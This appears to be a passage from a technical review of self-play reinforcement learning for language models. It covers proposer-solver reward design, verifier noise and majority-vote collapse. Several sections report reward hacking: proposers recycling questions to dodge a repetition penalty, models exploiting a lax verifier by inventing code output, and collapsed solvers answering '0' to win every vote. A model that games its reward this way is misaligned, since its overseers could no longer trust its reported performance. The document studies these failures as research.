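Both papers have "Zero Data" in their titles. This means that during self-training, the model's updates use no human-written problems, answers or worked solutions, and no material from a stronger model. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's one starting example is a small exception. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues describe the method as using no "external human or distillation data", where distillation means learning from another model's output. That description is more accurate than the slogan on R-Zero's project page, "No data required", although the sentence before the slogan mentions the base model.

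The phrase doesn't cover the base model's training text or the benchmarks. Neither system trains on benchmark questions, but these human-written problems can still influence the designs, because the developers used benchmark scores to judge which parts helped. When Zhao and colleagues tried filling the initial buffer with LeetCode programs, they judged the change partly by its effect on coding benchmarks.

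*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea more literally, starting with two networks with random parameters instead of a base model. One writes programs for a very simple computer, and the other learns to predict the bytes that the programs produce. As the researchers used more computing power, the second network got steadily better at predicting real text, images and music, though neither network had trained on any such data. Prediction of this kind is a much more basic ability than solving mathematics problems. The researchers also used scores on real text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate, which they acknowledge as a limited leak of information from real data.

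### The design by late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had extended the proposer-solver design beyond short puzzles. *Agent0* added tools, *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) added images, and *SPADE* (2026) added self-generated software environments. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) records why its solver keeps making mistakes and writes new questions about those weaknesses. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores a simulated home or a set of apps and completes a task itself before setting it for the solver, but its difficulty reward, like R-Zero's, still peaks at a solve rate of one half.

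## What theory predicts about rewards for setting problems

Training makes a proposer write more of whatever earns it reward, so the reward formula suggests which kinds of problems it might come to set. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so an impossible problem earns the maximum. Learnability rewards are meant to rule out both impossible and trivial problems, but they can still favour problems with no definite answer, because a solver that guesses will be right some of the time.

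### Three problems and eight attempts

Suppose a proposer writes three problems that ask what a Python program prints, and the solver attempts each one eight times. The first two are sound, and the solver gets the first right four times and the second once. The third program prints two words in an order that changes at random from run to run. Its reference answer is whichever order came up when Python ran it, so the solver can only guess, with an even chance of being right.

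If *s* is the solve rate, Absolute Zero's reward is 1 − *s*, or zero when *s* is 0 or 1:

- The first problem earns 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.
- The second earns 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.
- The third earns about 0.5 on average. The exact figure is 0.496, because once in 256 times all eight guesses miss and the reward is 0 instead of 1.

The third figure assumes that no check removes the problem. Two random outputs agree half the time, so half of these problems would pass Absolute Zero's test for repeatable output. But the penalty of −1 for each rejected problem brings the average reward down to ½ × 0.496 − ½ × 1, or about −0.25. The check therefore discourages these problems even though it misses half of them. It doesn't catch a program that scrambles a number by fixed rules and prints whether the result is even, because that output never changes. A solver that can't follow the scrambling still has to guess,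 so the proposer still earns about 0.5.

R-Zero's reward is highest when exactly half of the answers match the most common answer. Ignoring the penalty for repetition, the first problem gets a reward of 1, because four of its eight answers are right and no wrong answer can be more common. The second problem's reward ranges from 0.25 to 1, depending on how its seven wrong answers are spread. It is 0.25 if all seven are the same, and 1 if four agree and the other three differ.

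For the coin-flip problem, the reward depends on how the eight guesses split:

| Split | Chance | Share in the majority | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | 70/256 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5–3 | 112/256 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 6–2 | 56/256 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 7–1 | 16/256 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 8–0 | 2/256 | 1 | 0 |

The average reward is (70 × 1 + 112 × 0.75 + 56 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.25) / 256, or about 0.73. With R-Zero's usual ten answers, the average is about 0.75, and its data filter would keep the question 89% of the time.

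Both rewards depend only on counts of answers, so a coin flip earns the same as a sound problem that the solver gets right half the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer to. Once the solver gets the sound problem right seven times out of eight, that problem earns only 0.125 under Absolute Zero's formula and 0.25 under R-Zero's. The coin flip still earns 0.5 and 0.73, because the solver can't get better at predicting it.

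*Skill Self-Play* uses a reward of the same shape as R-Zero's but also requires the proposer to supply an answer that matches the solver's most common one. With eight coin flips, this check would cut the average reward from 0.73 to about 0.23. It would also reject the sound problem that the solver got right once, since an answer given once in eight attempts can't be the most common.

The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't show that a proposer will find ambiguous problems before training ends. Experiments can test that by training proposers for a long time without a gate. If they wrote no more ambiguous problems than at the start, the worry would be mostly theoretical.

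### The noisy TV

Researchers on artificial curiosity ran into the same difficulty in the early 1990s. To get agents to explore without outside rewards, they rewarded them for finding things the agents predicted badly. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, explains that his 1990 system worked this way, on the optimistic assumption that a large error meant the agent was about to learn something. But an agent can also make large errors because it is looking at noise.

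The standard thought experiment is a "noisy TV" that shows something unpredictable whenever the agent changes the channel. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a TV in a simulated maze and confirmed that randomness can be a problem for curiosity-driven agents. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) adds that one attempted fix, which ignored anything the agent could not affect, failed once the agent had a remote control. A proposer always has this kind of control, because it writes the programs.

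Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward improvement instead of error. In the 2008 version, the agent stores everything it has observed and keeps learning to compress it, and its reward is the number of bits it saves. If its records took up 1,000 bits before learning and 940 after, it earns 60. The agent soon earns nothing from a black screen, which it can already compress almost completely, and it never earns anything from white noise, which it can't compress. Memorising the noise doesn't help, because the length of the compressing program counts too.

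*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a low-compute version of this idea in a grid world where half the cells show 200 fresh random bits on every visit. The best guess for each bit is 0.5, so the prediction error there can't fall below about 7.07 (√200 × 0.5). An agent rewarded for error would receive that amount on every visit, while one rewarded for improvement would soon receive nothing.

The equivalent would be to reward a proposer for each problem according to how much the solver improves after training on it. This assumes that the measured improvement is the kind people want. Schmidhuber openly assumes that explaining the past better can only help with later tasks.

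Measuring progress also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's agent has to test its compressor on its whole history, before and after learning. A language model would have to train on the problem and then attempt other problems, because on the same problem a memorised answer would look like progress. If its success rate on those other problems is about 50%, detecting a rise of one percentage point with reasonable confidence takes around 20,000 independent attempts before training and 20,000 after, while estimating a solve rate takes eight. A single training problem would usually change the success rate by much less than a point. Some builders therefore estimate progress from the solver's gradients instead.

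### PowerPlay's three conditions

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, replaced the measurement with a pass-or-fail test. His method searches for a new task together with a change to the solver, and accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

An impossible task fails the second condition, and a trivial one soon fails the first. The coin-flip problem could pass, though, because the changed solver only has to memorise the reference answer. Schmidhuber raises a similar worry, that a solver could keep setting aside an unused part of its memory for each new trivial task indefinitely. He expects limited storage to force the solver to reuse what it has learned, and thinks tasks that reuse old code will often be easier to find, but he leaves this to be tested experimentally.

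The conditions guarantee that the solver's repertoire grows and that it forgets nothing, but not that the repertoire is useful. Schmidhuber accepts that for some outside tasks, the tasks the solver sets itself won't help or will even slow learning.

The third condition takes the most computation. A system that retested every earlier task would need 499,500 retests to accept 1,000 tasks, even if its first candidate passed every time. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the solver each task uses and retesting only the tasks that a change could affect. This would avoid few retests in ordinary language model training, where most tasks share most of the parameters and each update changes many of them.

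### Regret

Regret is the gap between how well an agent did and how well it could have done. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) introduces PAIRED, a method that estimates regret with a second agent. One program designs an environment, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt it. The designer's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. This reward is zero for impossible environments, where both agents fail, and for trivial ones, where both succeed. The designer is rewarded for tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't do yet.

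This estimate assumes that the antagonist is good enough to show what is possible, and it requires training another agent. It also assumes that a high score reflects skill. No agent can average better than 50% at coin flips, so the true regret on the coin-flip problem is zero. But if each agent makes eight attempts, the antagonist's best score is almost certain to be 1 while the protagonist averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.5. Comparing the two agents' average scores would fix this.

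Even a perfect estimate of regret wouldn't show whether a task is worth learning. If the antagonist were better than the protagonist at twelve-digit multiplication, the designer would earn reward for setting more of those problems.

### How wrong the marks can be

Besides the choice of problems, an unreliable verifier can also make training harmful. According to *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), whether it does depends on a single number, *J*, which is the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.7.

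If *J* is positive, right answers score higher on average, so GRPO makes them more common. If it is negative, wrong answers become more common instead. In the simplest form of the model, where *p* is the chance of a wrong answer, *p* changes at the rate

−η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. So *p* falls towards 0 when *J* is positive, rises towards 1 when *J* is negative and does not change when *J* is zero.

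The derivation assumes small updates, an average over many samples, and a nonzero chance of a right answer at the start. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, *p* goes to 0 or 1; with the penalty, it settles in between. The derivation also assumes the verifier's mistakes are random, meaning the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, states the same condition for its version of the result.

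Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly corrupting the marks while they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. The model solved about 12.8% of separate test problems before training and the following shares after 1,410 steps:

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
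| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction changes at zero, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that any positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy, only more slowly. These runs were too short to test that, and their accuracies were still far apart when they ended.

With perfect marks, the speed of learning in this model is proportional to (*p*(1 − *p*))^1.5, which is highest when the solver is right half the time. This result is the best formal support for rewarding medium difficulty. It fits R-Zero's reward better than Absolute Zero's, because the formula implies that the solver learns about 3.5 times faster from a problem it gets right half the time than from one it gets right one time in eight. But the formula describes how fast the solver masters that one problem, and it also contains *J*, which can't be determined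 from a solve rate. If the marks on a problem are coin flips, *J* is zero and the solver learns nothing, even though its apparent solve rate is the ideal one half.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, dropped the assumption that the verifier's mistakes are random. They trained models on decimal sums with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stuck below its normal level. When it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models started writing Python-like code and making up the code's output. They found that training could collapse completely even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. This undermines Rad and colleagues' practical advice to measure *J* early, since the model can learn to produce the mistakes that the verifier misses.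 It doesn't refute their equation, which allows *J* to change during training.

Ordinary leaky tests may be less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) registered its predictions in advance and used real test suites that let some faulty programs through but still had a positive *J*. In this case, the theory predicts that the faulty programs that pass will not become more common and will die out. They did not become more common in any of the three model families, but they became rarer in only one. In the other two, their share stayed flat, and a follow-up with twice as much training didn't change this.

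### When a vote replaces the answer key

Under majority voting, *J* varies from question to question. The vote is a perfect verifier when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, the vote accepts the most common mistake and rejects every right answer, so *J* is negative.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate how this reward changes the solver. For a single question, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the best policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. If β is 1 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 60%, three full rounds raise it to 80%, 92% and 97%.

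Their theorem is that the probability of the majority answer tends to 1, so the model ends up certain of whichever answer it favoured at the start. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. Those assumptions aren't quite enough, because the probability could rise by smaller and smaller amounts and level off at, say, 70%. The theorem also requires that the updates don't shrink too fast.

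The assumption of a stable majority is weakest on the questions for which R-Zero rewards its proposer most. If a solver gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a vote among ten of its answers picks the less common one about 17% of the time and ties about 20% of the time. The theorem also applies only to a fixed question, so it doesn't cover a proposer that keeps replacing the questions.

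He and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence in place of the vote. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. On the other three it switched, twice to the right answer and once to a wrong one. A method that regularly overturned wrong majorities on its own training questions would count against the theory.

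But training a model on wrong answers to one question can still improve its answers to others, at least for a while. When He and colleagues trained the model on single problems where its most rewarded answers were mostly wrong, it still went from wrong to right on two problems it had never seen. In longer training on a large problem set, nearly all the settings they tried eventually lost their gains, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps.

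In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) extend the theory to the choice of questions. Their idealised system favours questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and they prove that training on these makes the solver more consistent even on the least favourable mix of questions within a certain distance of the original one. Their accuracy guarantee depends on the solver's initial majority votes. If those are wrong on 20% of questions, the guaranteed upper bound on the error rate never falls below 20%, however long training lasts. They describe this as sharpening, "not the acquisition of answers the initial model could not produce".

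The proof requires that, at the start, the solver's most likely answer lead the second most likely by a fixed margin on essentially every question. This excludes questions, such as coin flips, where the top two answers are about equally likely. The proof also assumes that the system can sample exactly the questions the theory calls for, but the working version only approximates this sampling.

### Whether there is anything left to learn

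A self-set curriculum can also stall when every mark is correct, if the problems contain nothing new. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, try to measure what is left. They take a learner of limited size and computing power and look for the model of the data that minimises this sum:

length of the model + bits needed to encode the data using the model

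The first term, called epiplexity, is the structure that the learner can pick up, and the second is whatever still looks random to it. Very easy problems score low on both. A thousand coin flips score almost nothing on the first term and about 1,000 bits on the second. The output of the program that scrambles a number looks like coin flips to a weak learner, but a stronger one can find structure in it, so the measure depends on the learner as well as the problems.

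The definitions are exact, but the argument built on them is mostly by analogy. Liu and colleagues borrow a theorem about one-way permutations, which are functions that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. According to the theorem, a learner with limited computing power finds it harder to predict the input from the output than the output from the input, and the gap grows with the size of the input. They compare setting a problem to running such a function forwards and solving it to running it backwards. This analogy helps explain why a weak proposer might teach a stronger solver, but no theorem shows that language models behave this way.

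The paper also argues that lasting improvement needs three things: a proposer and verifier that keep up with the solver, a model or computing budget that grows, and information from outside the system. It calls all three necessary but doesn't prove that a system without them must stall. Its evidence comes from small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of puzzle. Induction problems had the most learnable structure, and the amount of structure fluctuated over repeated rounds of self-play instead of rising.

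Like learning progress, epiplexity takes a lot of compute to estimate, because it requires training a model on the problems and adding up how much its predictions improve. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) tries a less compute-intensive proxy, which scores how hard each answer is to predict. The system then weights its training by how far that score departs from the previous round's average. The solver's reward still comes from a majority vote, so the method doesn't correct wrong pseudo-labels.

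Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that learnable structure may be of no use for the task people care about. Twelve-digit multiplication, for example, has plenty of learnable structure. The claim in their title is still testable, because it would be refuted if a system kept improving on outside benchmarks while the learnable information in its problems stayed flat.

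## Long runs and replications of self-set curricula

Theory offers reasons why a self-set curriculum might stall but doesn't predict when. Several groups have rebuilt such systems or run them for more rounds than usual. These runs are still short by the standards of ordinary training, and many lasted no more than 200 steps. Most show a quick gain followed by a plateau or a decline.

### Harder questions, worse answers

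R-Zero's pseudo-labels come from a majority vote. To check them, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds of training with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They compared the labels with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that they assumed was always right. They also tested the solver from each round on all three sets of questions:

| Questions from | Untrained model | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 | Pseudo-labels correct |
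|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 79% |
| Round 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63% |

The labels got worse because the questions got harder. The solver from round 1 gets 59% of the first set right but only 47% of the third, and on any one set, later solvers do about as well as earlier ones or slightly better. With 200 questions, each label accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop from 79% to 63% is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the last step could be.

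The decline in label accuracy is more certain than its exact level. In an appendix, the same researchers used Google's Gemini to check the labels and found accuracy of 71% after the first round, 48.8% after the third and 42.2% after the fourth. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar system that asks questions about images. In the paper's own check of 500 generated questions about images, human raters found 24% of majority-vote labels wrong.

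R-Zero's performance on mathematics benchmarks eventually declines, but Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause. They trained models of three sizes, and at each stage the labels were about equally accurate in all three. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, when 70.6% of its labels were right. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving after three rounds, with 48.8% right. So no single level of accuracy sets off the decline. Wrong labels could still be the main cause, though, because a smaller model may start to decline at a lower error rate.

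Huang and colleagues also conclude that larger models go more rounds before their performance declines. The evidence for this is thin, since the mid-sized model's peak score, in the second round, was only 0.01 points higher than its score in the first.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports five rounds of R-Zero. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average had fallen from its peak of 49.1 to 42.9, almost exactly where it started. The 8-billion-parameter model's average also fell, to 53.1, but stayed about 4 points above its starting score. The 4-billion-parameter model's scores before training and after round 3 match those on R-Zero's project page to two decimal places, so Li, He and colleagues presumably copied them, and only the later rounds are new evidence.

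### Chickens, rabbits and motorbikes

Li, He and colleagues attribute the decline to a "diversity illusion", in which the questions look varied but exercise the same few skills. They show R-Zero's proposer avoiding its repetition penalty by reusing questions from earlier rounds, or by changing the story and keeping the mathematics. For example, a question about 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs and one about 20 motorbikes and cars with 56 wheels would both reduce to *x* + *y* = 20 and 2*x* + 4*y* = 56.

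To measure this, the researchers had a coding model turn each question into a Python function that solves it, using neutral names like *x* instead of words like "chickens". A second model converted each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar procedures. By this measure, R-Zero's questions became more alike both within and between rounds, even as its own repetition penalty fell. GPT-4o also compared new questions with their three nearest predecessors, and judged 71% of the new questions to be repeats at first and 84% by the end.

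Some of that rise was expected, because the pool of earlier questions grows every round, which makes a close match easier to find. But R-Diverse, the team's modified version of R-Zero, also has a growing pool, and its share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. R-Diverse penalises a question for resembling any earlier one in the embedding and mixes old questions into the solver's training. Its mathematics average was still rising after five rounds, at 52.6 for the smaller model and 56.5 for the larger.

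The GPT-4o comparison is better evidence than the embedding measure that the questions differ, because R-Diverse trains its proposer directly against that measure. R-Zero's proposer was certainly satisfying its penalty without doing what the penalty was for. It is less clear whether that caused the decline, because most of R-Zero's questions were already repeats at the first measurement, when its scores were still rising.

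### Absolute Zero under inspection

Absolute Zero gets its answers by running Python, so its labels can't deteriorate the way R-Zero's do. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025) used Absolute Zero's original code to train code-specialised Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They collected 800 deduction problems, sampled every 25 training steps, and had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each one eight times, both with and without self-training. Later problems had lower solve rates and longer answers, so the curriculum got harder.

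Meanwhile, the models' output became less varied. Chae and colleagues tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Entropy dropped in both models and was consistently lower in the solver role than in the proposer role. In the smaller model, it stayed higher when they stopped training the proposer.

They also tested whether self-training had extended the range of problems the models could solve, using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never the rest, while another has a 10% chance on every problem. The first scores higher with one attempt (50% to 10%), but the second scores higher with 50, because it solves over 99% of the problems at least once. On two coding benchmarks and AIME, the self-trained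 models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many. This suggests that self-training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. However, the base models' lead at large *k* was not statistically significant, so the results don't show that self-training reduced the range of problems the models could solve.

Chae and colleagues add a formal argument that self-training can't produce solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. This rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability. In practice, though, training can't reward a solution that never appears among the model's attempts.

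A further test replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward with one that, like R-Zero's, peaks at a solve rate of one half. In theory, problems at that solve rate should be better for training, but the final accuracy was 2% lower. A difference that small might not appear again if the test were repeated, but the result provides no evidence that the shape of the original reward was limiting Absolute Zero's performance.

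Lucy Wingard, Gareth Tan and Lily Li independently rebuilt Absolute Zero in about five days as a project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety. To save time, they used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and replaced general Python puzzles with one kind of modular arithmetic. A typical problem is to find the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and then divided by 7, which is 5. Over 200 epochs, accuracy on separate problems rose by about 10 percentage points.

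Little of that gain can have come from a self-set curriculum. Until about step 180, the proposer kept formatting its problems wrongly, and each time the program gave the solver a problem prepared in advance instead. When the proposer finally got the format right, its reward rose only from negative to zero, the reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. The solver's accuracy on the separate problems dropped at the same moment. Wingard suspects that learning to format proposals interfered with solving, and that accuracy might have recovered in a longer run. She also notes that other researchers had improved Qwen models with spurious rewards, and that the team had no time to try a different model family. The project shows that outsiders can build the loop but provides little evidence about whether it works.

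### A search agent that peaked early

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer also searches Wikipedia and writes questions whose answers it has found there, so the reference answer doesn't depend on a vote. The proposer's reward is highest when exactly one of the solver's five attempts is right. Yue, Upasani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured the share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks.

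Both solvers peaked within about 50 steps. A second round added 1.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger. In the third round, the smaller model gained another 0.7 points but the larger one lost 1.2, and further rounds improved both models little or not at all. This is the opposite of R-Zero's pattern, in which the bigger models kept improving for longer.

The larger model's drop in score may not mean much. More than half of it came from Bamboogle, a benchmark of only 125 questions, on which the model got 40 right instead of 45. Yue and colleagues also report that the numerical codes representing the model's text were inconsistent from one search step to the next, which made training unstable. This fault affected the larger model more often, and it could cause a plateau even with a good curriculum.

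### Systems that kept improving

The best counterexample is *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a system for models that handle images. A proposer describes a picture and writes questions about it, a coder writes a program that draws the picture, and a solver answers the questions. The solver trains on majority-vote labels, as in R-Zero, yet the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model was still improving after five rounds of 20 steps each. The table compares MM-Zero with the other systems, with Dr. Zero's scores as percentages. The systems use different benchmarks, so only their trends are comparable, except for R-Zero and R-Diverse, whose scores can be compared directly.

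| System and model size | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse, 4 billion | 42.6 | – | – | 50.7 | – | 52.6 |
| Dr. Zero, 3 billion | – | 30.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | – | – |
| Dr. Zero, 7 billion | – | 36.6 | 37.2 | 36.0 | – | – |
| MM-Zero, 8 billion | 50.7 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 54.5 |

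The text of *MM-Zero* gives the final score as 56.6, but the ten benchmark results in its table average 54.5. More than half of the total gain came in the first round, and the last two rounds together added 0.4 points. The researchers extended only this model to five rounds. Over the first three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 53.5 to 52.8 to 53.4, and a third model went from 55.2 to 56.1 to 56.0, which look much more like plateaus. Still, the five-round run went 100 steps without a decline, whereas R-Zero was falling by step 60, so majority voting evidently doesn't necessarily cause a decline that early.

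Label accuracy fell over time in R-Zero but rose in EasyRL, a method Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*. They started with 2,000 easy mathematics problems with known answers and 18,000 harder ones without. EasyRL trains a model on the easy set, then uses it to label the harder problems. It accepts an answer if two attempts agree, reconsiders some of the others and leaves the most doubtful for a later round. Label accuracy rose over three rounds for both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models. The larger model's average mathematics score rose from 45.3 after the first round to 50.6 after the third.

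EasyRL has no proposer, so its result doesn't contradict R-Zero's. Its solver improved while its pool of problems stayed the same, so one would expect its labels to get better. R-Zero's solver also held steady or improved on a fixed set of questions, but its proposer kept posing harder ones. EasyRL also had 2,000 correct answers to train on throughout, so the fixed pool can't be the only reason its labels improved.

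Heakl and colleagues report that gains continued when each round used new questions. Their system turns an image into a structured record, from which fixed programs written by people generate questions and compute the answers. Human raters judged 94% of those answers correct. The gain for a 2-billion-parameter model grew from 3.18 points after one round to 3.84 after three.

### What a plateau could mean

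The curriculum may have degenerated because the proposer exploited its reward. R-Zero's recycled questions fit this explanation. Without its reward for varied pictures, MM-Zero drifted towards easily drawn types such as histograms while its scores fell, which also fits.

The solver may instead have stopped varying its answers, which would leave GRPO without a training signal. The falling entropy in Absolute Zero and Dr. Zero fits this explanation. But Dr. Zero's smaller solver had settled at low entropy by the end of the first round and still improved in the next two. Low entropy can also mean that a model has learned the right answers.

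A small model might also have reached its limit. That can't fully explain R-Zero's results, because R-Diverse got the same 4-billion-parameter model to 52.6 on the same benchmarks, well above R-Zero's peak of 49.1. A limit would also explain scores that level off better than scores that fall back to where they began.

Finally, a model may already score too close to a benchmark's maximum for further progress to show. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but around 10% on the two AIME competitions. Saturation can hide progress on individual tests, but it doesn't explain a falling average.

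Watching more runs wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the suspected causes change together. As R-Zero trained, its questions got harder and more repetitive and its labels got worse, and then its scores fell. With four or five measurements per run, almost any of these trends will correlate with the decline. The trends can also cause one another. Repetitive questions can make a solver's answers more uniform, and because the proposer is rewarded for questions that get varied answers, it then has fewer questions that earn a reward, which encourages more repetition.

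Comparing different systems has a similar problem, because they differ in several ways at once. R-Diverse changed both the penalty and the solver's training mix, and MM-Zero added pictures, a third role and several new rewards. To find out whether wrong labels caused R-Zero's decline, researchers would need to train two copies of the solver on the same questions, one with the voted answers and one with correct answers. If both declined, wrong labels would not be the main cause.

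## Controlled experiments on collapse

In 2025, Shafayat and colleagues compared training on answers chosen by vote with training on correct answers, using human-written problems. Two studies from 2026 changed one part of a self-play loop at a time. Pu and colleagues varied the rewards and the data gate for programming exercises, and Bailey and colleagues varied how a proposer learned to write theorems. These experiments are the best evidence so far about what causes a collapse. They used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on tasks that a program can check, mostly with one run per condition.

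### The same problems, marked two ways

Shafayat and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. They rewarded one copy for each correct answer, and the other for each answer that matched the most common of its 32 attempts. On the DAPO problems, both improved at about the same rate for the first few hundred steps. The copy rewarded by majority vote then peaked at about 75% of the accuracy that the other eventually reached, and collapsed, while the other kept slowly improving. By step 1,200, the collapsed copy's usual answer was "1". The copies differed only in how they were rewarded, so the majority-vote reward caused the collapse.

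In a second comparison, the researchers had the original model vote on every problem before training began, and used the results as fixed labels. Training on these labels was stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on live votes. Many of the fixed labels were surely wrong too, so wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse. If the model gives the same stock answer to every problem, that answer wins every live vote, but it would match few of the fixed labels.

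The model collapsed sooner on harder problems. When it trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, it did not collapse in three passes through the set, though Shafayat and colleagues think it still could with more training. They could pick out an easy third without an answer key by choosing the problems on which the original model's answers agreed most. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on the full DAPO set and stayed stable on an easier one. These results suggest that self-set curricula that rely on votes are at risk of collapse. R-Zero, for example, rewards its proposer most for questions on which only half of the solver's answers agree.

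A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two answers from a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. But it gave 0 as its final answer to both, and received the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

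### Why voting works at first

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for the early gains. Each training step sums the adjustments from a batch of problems, and a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the votes are wrong about different problems for unrelated reasons, the bad adjustments mostly cancel out while the good ones add up.

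One experiment flipped about a fifth of the correct marks on a set of answers. Flipping marks at random left the expected update pointing in the right direction, with a similarity of 1.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match (the excess is measurement error). Flipping the marks of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones instead reduced the similarity to 0.29. When 31% of marks were flipped by this same rule, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

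A stock answer is an extreme case of a shared error, so this account fits the later collapse as well as the early gains. But Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first 20 steps of training, too few to show the gains turning into collapse. By step 20, the share of problems on which the model's majority answer was right had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct marks.

Rewarding the solver extra for rare answers can prevent the collapse, but it doesn't correct the votes. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove for a simplified model that a bonus treating all answers alike never changes how they rank by frequency, so it can keep the right answer among the solver's attempts but can't make it the most common one. In their test on mathematics problems, such a bonus prevented collapse and kept more right answers among the attempts,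 but it lowered accuracy on a single attempt.

### Seven versions of one loop

Pu and colleagues asked the same kind of question about a system that writes its own problems. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles for up to 700 steps, and the task was to predict what a Python program prints. Three parts of the loop had two settings each:

- **Proposer's reward:** always 1 minus the solver's success rate. Success meant matching either Python's real output or the output that the proposer had claimed.
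- **Solver's reward:** either a truthful reward for matching the real output or a self-consistency reward.
- **Data gate:** either strict, admitting only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or off, admitting anything the system could parse.

They ran seven of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the one with a strict gate, a truthful solver reward and a proposer that relied on its own claims.

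They also ran all seven in a small language invented for the study, which the model had never seen. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. A typical expression is ADD(x, MUL(y, y)), which gives 19 when x is 3 and y is 4. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, so outputs are never ambiguous.

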